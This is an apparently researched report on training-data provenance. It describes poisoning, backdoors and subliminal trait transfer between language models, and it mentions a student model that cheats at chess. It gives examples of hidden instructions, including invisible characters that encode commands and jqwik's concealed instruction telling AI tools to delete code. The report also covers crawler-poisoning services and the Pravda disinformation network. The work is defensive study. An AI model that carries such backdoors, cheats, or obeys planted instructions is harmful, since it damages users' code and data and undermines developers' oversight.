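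Some publishers and many AI companies sign their content too. The broadcaster France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, according to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular AI image and video generators and found C2PA manifests in the output of six. Three added only unsigned metadata, and one added only a visible watermark.

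Figures for signing support can overstate how much content is signed. In February 2025 the network company Cloudflare added support for content credentials. The 20% in the headline of PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* (2025) is the reach of Cloudflare's network, not the share of online images that have credentials.

The best measurement puts the share far lower, at least for news sites. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) checks news publishers' photographs every month. On 1 November 2026 its crawler analysed 7,350 images from 477 publishers and found C2PA manifests in about 40 of them (0.54%). Only 9.9% had any of IPTC's ordinary metadata, such as a caption or photographer's name, and 377 publishers embedded none.

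In the July run, 15 of 6,845 images had a manifest, and no newspaper or broadcaster had signed any of them. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists six signed by OpenAI, four by IPTC, three by Adobe and two by Canva. Thirteen manifests were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its image. IPTC says such mismatches typically occur when a content delivery network, which stores copies of a site's files close to its readers, recompresses the image.

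Unsigned credits are more common. In the same run, 7.1% of images had a named creator, according to IPTC's *Per-field breakdown*, but anyone who handles a file can change that name without leaving a trace.

According to IPTC's *About Metawatch*, the crawler takes up to 20 recent articles from each site and examines one main image from each. When metadata is missing, it can't determine whether the publisher never added it or some program removed it. Comparison with an earlier survey suggests that removal is getting worse. In 2018, 80% of editorial images had no embedded metadata, compared with 89.3% in September 2026, although the two surveys chose their images differently. Some individual publishers have improved a great deal. *USA Today*, for example, credited none of its images in 2019 and 95% in 2026. But over four runs in 2026, nine publishers started embedding metadata and eighteen stopped.

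### What happens after upload

According to C2PA's implementation guidance, platforms may routinely remove metadata, including manifests. Social media sites commonly do so when they resize or recompress a picture.

Most tests have measured whether platforms label AI-generated images and videos, which they often do by reading the files' metadata. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. The table compares Indicator's next audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, with uploads that Rijsbosch and colleagues made in September 2026.

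| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled in Rijsbosch's test, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% |
| TikTok | About 33% | 59% |
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |

The percentages in the last column come from 8 to 17 uploads per platform, and the two tests used different sets of generators, so they are weak evidence of a trend. They do show that platforms miss many marked files. Fifteen of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded contained machine-readable signals.

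Part of the problem is that companies use different formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) infers from Indicator's March results that Instagram read IPTC's metadata field but not C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn did the opposite. Pinterest read both but missed Google's manifests because Google's version of the format was more complex than OpenAI's.

Someone building a dataset needs the credentials to stay in the file, but a platform can read a manifest, display a label and then delete the manifest. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone. Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still detect the rest. Google's signal is a watermark in the pixels, so removing the metadata doesn't remove it. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a signal of its own to the files.

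If the publisher has stored a copy of the manifest in an online repository, software may be able to find it with an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. But fingerprints can match the wrong image, so C2PA recommends that a person review any manifest found this way. That could work for a journalist checking one photograph, but it is impractical for a dataset of millions of images.

### Signed text

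Nobody seems to have published a similar count for web pages. Signed pages are probably rarer than signed news photographs, since C2PA has supported plain text for only about a year. Even if publishers signed their pages as often as IPTC found manifests in photographs, more than 99% of a web corpus would be unsigned. If the developer uses the unsigned text, it could easily contain enough poisoned pages to create a simple backdoor.

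Some kinds of text are more likely to have an origin that can be checked. The US government signs Federal Register documents, and most large email services sign outgoing messages using DKIM, a standard that lets the recipient confirm the sending domain. Software packages can have unusually complete records. The download page for Encypher's C2PA library gives a SHA-256 hash for each file and a signed attestation that names the source repository, the exact version of the code and an entry in Sigstore's public log. Such records are rare for ordinary prose, the kind of text in which this library embeds hidden manifests.

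### Losing manifests during text cleaning

Ordinary text cleaning can destroy a manifest made of invisible characters. The manifest is stored in variation selectors, which Unicode puts in the same category as combining accents. One common way to strip accents is to separate each letter from its accent and delete everything in that category, which would also delete the manifest. Encypher's library also puts a zero-width no-break space in front of the manifest. A filter that removes zero-width characters would delete that space, and a validator might then fail to recognise the manifest.

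Developers also have a security reason to delete invisible characters. An attacker can use them to encode instructions to a model, and a person reviewing the page will see only the harmless visible text. A filter can't reliably tell these instructions from a manifest by their form alone, because both are long runs of variation selectors and an attacker can copy the few bytes that begin every manifest of this type.

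A developer can avoid the conflict by decoding the manifest, verifying its signature and saving the result in a separate record before deleting the characters. This isn't possible if somebody else has already cleaned the text.

Text extraction causes a similar loss for web pages. The extraction program keeps the main text and discards the head section, where C2PA puts a manifest in HTML. The archived copy of the page still has the manifest, unless the publisher stored it elsewhere and linked to it. The archive then has only the link, and the manifest may be gone when a developer looks for it.

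### Web crawls and pretraining corpora

Common Crawl keeps good records by the standards of the lower two levels. It stores each page with its URL, the time of the visit, the server's IP address and a hash of the content. A developer who uses the archive therefore has a URL and a hash for every page, but both come from Common Crawl, not the publisher.

The hash uses SHA-1, which is older than SHA-256. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker who wrote both versions of a page could in principle swap one for the other without changing the hash. But nobody has shown a practical way to match the hash of a page that someone else wrote, so an altered copy of the tax authority's page would still not match the recorded hash.

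Corpora built from the archive keep different amounts of this information. C4 gives each page's address and the time of the crawl. FineWeb adds the identifier of the original Common Crawl record, so a developer can return to the archived page and compare it with the extracted text. The Pile, a widely used corpus released in 2020, labels each document only with the name of the collection it came from, so a developer who found a false tax allowance among its web pages could not tell which site had published it. Companies rarely publish the corpora behind their commercial models, so outsiders can't tell how much of this information the companies' records contain.

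Deduplication can remove most of the addresses. In Olmo 3's pipeline, each text left after deduplication represented about four documents on average, so a corpus that keeps one address per text would lose about three in four addresses.

The missing addresses matter when a developer tries to revoke a source. A search for a malicious site's address will miss any text that the corpus records only under another site. Revoking a site could also delete genuine text. If a malicious site copied a page from the tax authority and the corpus kept only the malicious site's address, revoking that site would delete the authority's text. A corpus like RefinedGAW, which summarises all the addresses where crawlers found a text, lets the developer avoid both mistakes.

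Even a complete list of web addresses doesn't identify the writers. Text on a news site may be a reader's comment, and a domain may have changed owners since an earlier crawl. To know who was responsible for a page, the developer would need at least the date of the crawl and some way to separate the main text from contributions by the public.

Text from websites with well-known owners may also be getting harder to collect. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, examined websites' instructions to crawlers. These instructions fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4, but more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. A developer who obeys them could lose pages from identifiable publishers faster than pages from anonymous ones.

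### Fine-tuning sets

The Data Provenance Initiative's first large audit, published in 2023, traced the sources and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets, mainly ones used for fine-tuning. It found that licences on popular hosting sites were missing at rates above 70% and wrong at rates above 50%. This shows how easily facts about a dataset get lost when people copy and repackage it, although a wrong licence isn't a security problem in itself.

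A second audit, in 2024, traced nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets back to their sources. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets came with restrictions on commercial use, so many of those restrictions were missing from the datasets' licences. The audits did not test whether anyone could verify who wrote a particular example. They also covered public datasets, while leading developers do much of their fine-tuning on private ones.

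A dataset's hash is easier to find than an accurate history of its data. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such datasets, stores them under version control, which gives each version a hash. A developer can use the hash to make sure everyone on a team trains on the same version, but it doesn't show where the uploader got each example.

Developers can keep better records of data they pay for. They know which company supplied a batch, and they can require a hash and a signature on delivery. To find one dishonest worker among hundreds, they also need the labelling software to store a worker's identifier with each example. If the supplier subcontracts some of the work, the developer may know only the supplier's name.

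User feedback, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, normally comes from an account. Nearly all of it therefore has provenance at the lowest level, but the account may be tied only to an email address. One person can open many accounts, so a developer's limit on feedback per account may not limit feedback per person.

### Document stores and web search

The operator of a retrieval index can check the origin of most documents by controlling how they arrive. GOV.UK Chat receives its pages directly from the government's publishing system, so its operator knows where every page came from, even if the pages have no signatures. Most companies' document stores record which account uploaded or edited a file, and when.

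This record often identifies the person who saved a file rather than its source. If an employee downloads a supplier's price list and saves it to a shared drive, the system records the employee's name. Someone investigating a false price would have to ask the employee where the file came from. Software could record the address a file was downloaded from, but that record would be lost if the employee pasted the text into a new document.

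Email is easier to check, as long as the company does so when the message arrives. Checking a DKIM signature requires a public key that the sender publishes online and replaces from time to time. Editing or reformatting the message also breaks the signature. A company whose index stores only the cleaned text of old emails therefore can't rely on checking them later.

Systems that search the open web have little information about the origin of each result beyond its address. Some search services supply extracted text or a stored copy, which the operator can compare with the current page only by fetching that page separately. The operator can fetch the page over an encrypted connection, then hash and sign what arrives, but a page that a stranger published five minutes earlier would pass these steps as easily as a page from the tax authority.

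### What disclosure laws require

AI transparency laws have begun to require more information about training data, but mostly in summary form. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, providers list their main datasets and, if they scraped the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. An attacker's website with 250 poisoned pages would be unlikely to appear on the list. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that companies that sign the EU's code of practice also commit to publishing information about which web crawlers they use.

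California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering at least twelve topics, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). An illustrator may learn from a summary which datasets a company used and when it collected them. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

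Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets that are valuable because they are not public (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues. The appeals court heard arguments on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force for now. CAIDP, which supports the law, says in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply.

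The AI Act requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on each item of audio, image, video or text that their AI systems generate. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. A later regulation gave providers of older systems four more months, until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

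These marks identify content as AI-generated but need not identify its publisher. A false tax page written by a person needs no mark. Unmarked text could have come from a person or an older model, or someone could have removed the mark. Neither the AI Act nor AB 2013 requires publishers to sign human-written text or developers to disclose where a particular training document came from.

The marking rule could still help developers sort what they collect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that text from Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August will contain watermarks, and that files will include signed provenance metadata where the format supports it. Anthropic also promises to help outsiders detect these marks. A developer who can detect them could look for model-written text in a new crawl, although text from older models and from companies that ignore the rule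 would be unmarked.

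## Data written by other models

A watermark can show that a model wrote a page, but not what the model worked from. Developers now use a great deal of synthetic data, which includes text that a model writes from scratch, rephrases or translates, and labels that a model attaches to other people's text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues released 486 billion tokens of web text that a model had rewritten, and they cite another team that rephrased two trillion. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a recipe for training a model on synthetic text alone.

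Rephrasing defeats most of the checks that work on ordinary pages. If a model turns the tax page into questions and answers, as in *FineInstructions*, the page's hash and signature can't verify the new text. The text's last author is now the model, and the record no longer links it to the tax authority unless the pipeline keeps the page's address. Niklaus and colleagues found that generators larger than a billion parameters generally brought no further benefit, so even a small contractor can afford to rewrite web pages in bulk, and the developer may not know which model was used.

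### Subliminal learning

Generated text can also carry traits of the model that wrote it, even when the text has nothing to do with them. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and the lists of numbers in *Homeopathic Learning* that taught a model to answer in German are one example. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

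1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

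In Cloud's tests with GPT-4.1, student models named the teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A misaligned teacher also passed on its tendency to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

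Rewritten sentences can have the same effect. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had teacher models that favoured particular animals paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They kept only the paraphrases that another model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness. Students of the teacher that favoured dolphins still chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was 11 points for eagles and small or uncertain for three other animals. Even when the teacher that favoured dolphins paraphrased insults about them, its students' preference for dolphins rose by 18 points. A model could therefore rewrite the tax page with every figure correct and still pass on its own preference.

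The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's output shifts the student in nearly the same direction. That direction corresponds to owls only in models that represent owls in the same way, and unrelated models generally don't.

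Whether the trait passes on also depends on how the developer trains the student. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named cats 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, but 87% of the time when it was trained with the smallest kind of adapter, a compact set of extra weights. With 500,000 lists, Feng and colleagues found strong transfer even without adapters, contrary to Nief and colleagues' earlier conclusion that the effect was a by-product of them. A developer could therefore find nothing wrong with a dataset in one training run, then pass it to a colleague whose settings bring the trait out.

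The wording of the test also affects the result. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in only 13% without them. The original model mentioned wolves in 9%.

### Traits that matter more than owls

Student models can also pick up behaviours more useful to an attacker than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on lists of numbers, answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's. In another test, the teacher cheated at computer chess, and its student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

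In these two tests, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which contain far more information than the text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), the teachers refused almost every request that contained a trigger. Students trained on text from these teachers refused about 1% of such requests, hardly more than untrained models, while students that copied the teachers' probabilities refused up to 85.5%. A developer who buys only text is therefore safer from this kind of backdoor than one who copies a model's probabilities. But the protection isn't complete, since Dubiński and colleagues also transferred the French backdoor through ordinary output from a different kind of teacher, using 4.5 million lists.

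Training on answers from an unrelated teacher model doesn't remove every risk either. In Draganov, Dur and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a teacher with a hidden preference for the United Kingdom gave short answers to everyday requests, and the researchers deleted any that seemed to refer to the country. Students from other model families still acquired the preference. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in about half of the tests, and in 44% when another model had first paraphrased every answer. A filtering model given an exact description of the attack flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers.

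Feng and colleagues cite later work in which people and models could often find faint traces of the preference in this data, so a better inspector might have caught more. Dilution also weakened the attack, unlike in Anthropic's backdoor experiment. With one target, 2,000 poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so the share mattered more than the number. Dilution therefore offers little protection to a developer who has one model write the whole set.

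### What a record adds to a filter

In the number experiments, lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats and from a neutral one both pass the filter. A record of which model wrote each list, and under what instructions, would distinguish them. The developer could then examine the teacher directly, which is much easier than looking for its preferences in the numbers. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and testing the generating model may still work where filtering fails.

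Recording only the model's name would not be enough, because in most of these experiments the loving teacher and the neutral one were the same model with different instructions. Developers also can't count on working out the generator later. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) reports that identifying the exact generator becomes much less accurate after paraphrasing.

Even a complete provenance record won't reveal an undiscovered trait in a teacher model, but once someone discovers the trait, the developer can use the record to find all the data that model wrote.

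### How ordinary poison spreads

A poisoned model can also reproduce the attacker's content explicitly in its output. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on data that was 2% poison, having it answer ordinary questions, and counting the answers that contained the attacker's content.

Ordinary poison hardly spread. Most of the backdoors worked on the poisoned model at least 85% of the time, but the attacker's content appeared in less than 0.5% of the generated answers in all but one test, where the figure was 1.1%. The main reason is that few people ask about the attacker's subject. In the question sets the researchers examined, at most 0.24% of questions were related to it, and poisoning the first model more heavily wouldn't make such questions more common. De Muri, Vero and colleagues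 (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, likewise found that earlier backdoors mostly failed to pass from teacher to student, though backdoors designed to do so did.

Liang and colleagues then changed the attack so that the poisoned model would repeat the content in answers to unrelated questions. The share of generated answers containing it often rose above 50% and reached 88% in one test. They report that the attack then worked about as well on the next model as on the first. However, the change made several of the backdoors less reliable on the first model.

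This poison is readable, so a filter can look for it. A check for sudden drops in the text's probability caught 87% of the poisoned examples when the researchers inserted the content at random places, but only about 30% when they disguised it. It also flagged 14% of clean examples.

Provenance would help with the clean-up. A developer who finds poisoned content in generated answers and deletes those answers may get replacements from the same poisoned model. If the record names the generator and links to its training data, the developer can stop using that model, and its owner can look for the original poison in that data.

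### What the record should hold

A useful record covers the generator's history as well as the text's. The table lists its main parts.

| Entry | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Generator's exact version, and the date | Separates output from before and after a change to the model |
| Generator's base model and training data | Leads to earlier poison, and shows whether the student shares the base model |
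| Full prompt, hidden instructions and settings | Exposes a biased instruction, and allows a repeat of the run |
| Seed documents, with hashes | Leads to the pages behind a false statement |
| Models that checked or selected the output | Exposes bias in what they kept |

The last entry matters because a model can pass on a preference without writing anything. In one method that Feng and colleagues tested, a model instructed to love owls chose examples from an existing set of preferred and rejected answers, and models trained on its choices came to favour owls. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a tool for generating such data, notes that rejected examples are often as useful to developers as the final ones.

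Existing tools record some of the provenance of model-written data. *DataDreamer* (2024) describes a tool that stores the name of each model and dataset, the date, and a hash covering the inputs and settings of every step so far. The date matters because companies can update a model without changing its name. The hash can confirm that two runs had the same set-up, but nobody can recover the seed documents from it, so the pipeline has to list those separately.

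Provenance records can look complete and still have gaps. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, audited a private pipeline that produces synthetic Japanese speech about care handovers. All 113 sampled recordings were linked to a transcript, notes and a checklist of facts. But the generators' names could refer to different versions over time, individual clips did not identify the speech software, and one checking prompt had no version number. With these gaps, nobody could reconstruct exactly how a given recording was made.

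### One poisoned page in ten

Suppose a developer asks a model to write a single guide from ten pages about income tax. Nine pages state the correct allowance, but the tenth, written by a stranger, puts it £1,000 too high, and the guide repeats the stranger's figure.

An investigator who has only the guide might reasonably blame the model for making the figure up. A list of the ten pages lets the investigator open each one and find the false figure within minutes. The list needs hashes and stored copies, because the stranger may have corrected the page by then. The investigator could then use the lineage graph to find every other text that drew on the same page. If all ten pages were correct, the investigator would examine the prompt and the generator next.

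The case is harder when the guide gives the correct allowance. The stranger's page is still among its sources and may have influenced another sentence, but a list of sources doesn't show which page each sentence came from. Chang and Zhu point out that a recorded path from a source to a result does not prove that the source caused it. The developer could rerun the generator without the suspect page if the record includes the generator's exact version and settings. Because models' output is usually partly random, the developer would need several runs to distinguish the page's influence from chance.

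### Marking text by its worst source

The developer also has to decide how much to trust the guide. On Patil's scale, an agency's own pages score 0.8 and an unsigned page scores 0.1. If the nine correct pages all came from the tax authority, the average would be 0.73, above Patil's minimum of 0.6 for financial questions, and the stranger's figure would pass because of the authority's high scores. If the guide instead took the score of its worst source, 0.1, the system would refuse it.

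The worst-source rule is safer, but its marks can spread quickly. If a share *p* of pages has a bad mark and each new text draws on *k* pages chosen at random, then

share of new texts marked = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The table assumes that each text draws on ten others, and that the texts from one round become the sources for the next.

| Pages marked at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
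|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Marks spread this way only when a pipeline combines sources. If it rewrites one page at a time, as Niklaus and colleagues did, *k* is 1 and the marked share stays the same no matter how many rounds follow. A developer can therefore slow the spread by combining fewer pages, or only pages from the same publisher.

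The choice of mark matters even more. Almost every web page is unsigned, so a mark for unsigned sources would cover nearly the whole corpus after one round, and the developer would learn nothing from it. A mark for pages from a source caught planting poison would start out rare and stay useful for longer. Counting the generator's own training data among the sources would also make the mark useless, because most models have learned from the open web and a single bad page there would mark everything they write. It makes more sense to keep separate marks for the seed documents and the generator.

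Keeping the marks separate also lets each be cleared in its own way. If the only known fault in the stranger's page is the allowance, an editor can compare the guide's figure with the tax authority's and clear the mark if they match. Reading the guide isn't enough to clear a mark against the generator, because the filtered lists of numbers looked harmless too. The developer would have to regenerate the guide with a different model, preferably one that doesn't share a base with the model in training.

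## What attackers can do with a valid or trusted origin

Comparing a doubtful figure with the tax authority's page helps only if the authority's page is right. An attacker who can sign as the authority can make it wrong. In the later RAGShield paper, Patil gives a short proof that signature checks alone do nothing to stop this:

1. The attacker holds a valid private key.
2. The attacker changes a number in a document and signs the new version with that key.
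3. The defence verifies the signature and admits the document.

The attack therefore succeeds as often as it would with no defence. Insiders in Patil's earlier experiment did exactly as well against the signature layer as they did with no defence in place. The proof assumes that one valid signature is enough, so requiring two people to sign each change would at least force the attacker to obtain a second key.

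The signed record is still useful afterwards because it identifies the key that signed the altered page. Patil connects this with non-repudiation, a security requirement meant to stop people from plausibly denying what they did. But the key only gives investigators a starting point, because its owner may have altered the page or someone else may have stolen the key and done it.

### Stolen identities and faulty devices

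The clearest recent cases come from software packages, many of which already carry signed records, called attestations, of how they were built. In May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious packages under the identity of TanStack, which makes tools for web developers. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for these records, the attacker got code into TanStack's automated release system and took the temporary credential the system used to prove its identity. The packages carried valid attestations that pointed to the correct source repository and release process. SLSA states that valid provenance did not protect against the attack.

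The next month an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used it to add malicious code without review. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 32 affected packages, which together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week. The provenance records were accurate because Red Hat's own system had built the packages, including the malware.

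Neither attacker targeted training data, but Atlas, which signs each step of a training pipeline, relies on the same kind of attestation. An intruder with a data engineer's account might therefore add poisoned examples to a fine-tuning set in much the same way. Atlas's list of approved file hashes would prevent this only if the intruder's account couldn't also approve files.

A device can sign false content even if nobody has stolen its key. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a flaw in it on 4 September. The photographer Adam Horshack, who had found the flaw, later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued.

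After the revocation, a camera kept its certificate and could go on signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service. The available validation tools also didn't check for revocation by default, so they still accepted the pug image. When Horshack forced them to check, they rejected it. Nikon could not change this default because other people maintain the tools.

C2PA's "Valid" grade requires a certificate with no known revocation, so a validator that doesn't check for revocation can still give that grade to material signed with a revoked certificate. An operator who relies on signatures should therefore make sure the check is switched on, and should repeat it for material already in the index. The repeat check would also reject genuine photographs from the same few weeks, because Nikon revoked their certificates too.

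### Strangers' text on trusted sites

An attacker can publish from a trusted site without a signing key if the site lets anyone post. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which 13 words on a site such as Reddit, Wikipedia or Quora were often enough to make AI agents produce spam or scam content. If a retrieval index records only the domain, its operator has to trust or revoke all of Reddit's users together.

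Attackers can also get text into pretraining data by posting comments on ordinary websites. Graf and colleagues found that about 85% of the pages with comments in their sample ran on WordPress. They set up private WordPress sites with default settings, which allowed anonymous comments, and their automated posts went through without a login. They argue that because so many sites use the same software, wider use of logins, posting limits and moderation tools on such platforms could make large poisoning campaigns much harder.

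Developers can also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier, ideally before a model rewrites the pages as synthetic data. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from crude poison, such as text meant to trigger nonsense, but about two-thirds of the planted factual claims survived.

Code hosts have the same weakness. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a tool that packages deliberately faulty code as software projects and uploads them to GitHub. A record that contains only GitHub's address is almost no help in identifying who wrote the code. The account's name, age and earlier work would be more informative, although an attacker can prepare accounts in advance or take over old ones.

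### Owners who serve poison on purpose

Some attackers own the website being crawled. Poison Fountain, a project that launched in January 2026, asks website owners to feed faulty material to AI companies' crawlers. Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). A participating website passes a crawler's request to the project's server, which generates a new page of text or code each time. The crawler would record the website's address correctly, and its hash of the page would match what the website sent.

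Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of these pages. Three people checked 322 of them and found errors in 68%, including invented facts and programs with broken logic. One page reported a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. The researchers then ran the collection through the filters used for four well-known training datasets, and did the same with unfiltered code from GitHub and unfiltered pages from Common Crawl.

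| Filters | Poison Fountain output kept | Ordinary material kept |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| DCLM (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The figures for ordinary text are low mostly because only 28% of the Common Crawl sample was in English. When the filters removed Poison Fountain's text, it was usually because the text looked like technical documentation. The rule responsible removed even more of the genuine documentation the researchers tested.

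Very little of this output seems to have reached Common Crawl, the archive that many developers use. It stored 14 Poison Fountain pages between January and June 2026, all from the service developer's own server. The researchers checked one independent site that used the service and found no record of it in the archive. Their search would have missed sites that joined without announcing it, and commercial crawlers don't publish what they collect.

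Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain has changed a model, and Zhang and colleagues did not train one on its output. Anthropic's figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to how much of that output would be needed to change one, because those documents all paired the same trigger with the same response, whereas Poison Fountain's errors are unrelated to one another. Its output might make a model slightly worse at programming, but probably only in much larger amounts.

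Nepenthes, a related kind of tool, traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages, mainly to waste their time. Zhang and colleagues searched 443 million documents from FineWeb, a released corpus, and found one page from the maze.

Poison Fountain seldom serves the same page twice (98% of the collected pages were unique), so a list of known bad hashes is little use against it. A list of addresses works better but is hard to make complete. Posts on Reddit led the researchers to three sites whose output had reached Common Crawl. The posts did not lead them to two other sites, run by the developer of another crawler trap called Iocaine, and those two sites supplied 88.5% of all the output the researchers found there. Dates in the provenance record would also help. If a respectable site began serving poison in March, a model developer could drop its later pages and keep the earlier ones.

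Owners can also target models that read their material at runtime. The sole developer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, made it print an instruction for AI tools to delete jqwik tests and code. OSNews reports that the instruction is invisible to people in an ordinary terminal, although jqwik's documentation discloses it. A signature on that release would have been genuine because the developer made the change.

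Thomas Germain's hot dog article also had a valid origin. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier presents it as a case of training data poisoning. But chatbots were repeating the article within 24 hours, far too soon for a new round of pretraining, so they almost certainly found it through search.

### The Pravda network

Some publishers spread falsehoods from sites whose origin is well known. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network and found that they repeated the claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48% of cases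 and gave inconclusive answers in 18%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Sadeghi and Blachez also report that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and conclude that it was deliberately targeting AI models instead of human readers.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got very different results. They asked four chatbots each of 13 questions four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

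All 34 answers that cited Pravda answered NewsGuard's questions or similarly narrow ones the researchers wrote. None came from questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers therefore blame data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover, so a search finds little except the false story. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. NewsGuard's results have a separate category for debunked claims, so the last criticism is presumably about how it classified particular answers.

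Both explanations could be partly right. A propagandist who invents a story about an obscure laboratory creates the data void and fills it at the same time, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that voids can be artificial. Their study is small, with 416 answers to only 13 questions, but it is good evidence against the idea that the network had corrupted chatbots' answers on Russian affairs in general.

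Neither study establishes whether the false claims came from search results or from training. The difference matters because poison is much harder to remove from a trained model than from search results. To look for evidence about training, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for material from several propaganda operations (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). The lab then gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, the first sentence of known articles to see whether it would continue them word for word.

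| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier | Not tested, as most of it is newer than the model |
| An article by the Russian broadcaster RT | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost exactly |
| A site run by Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
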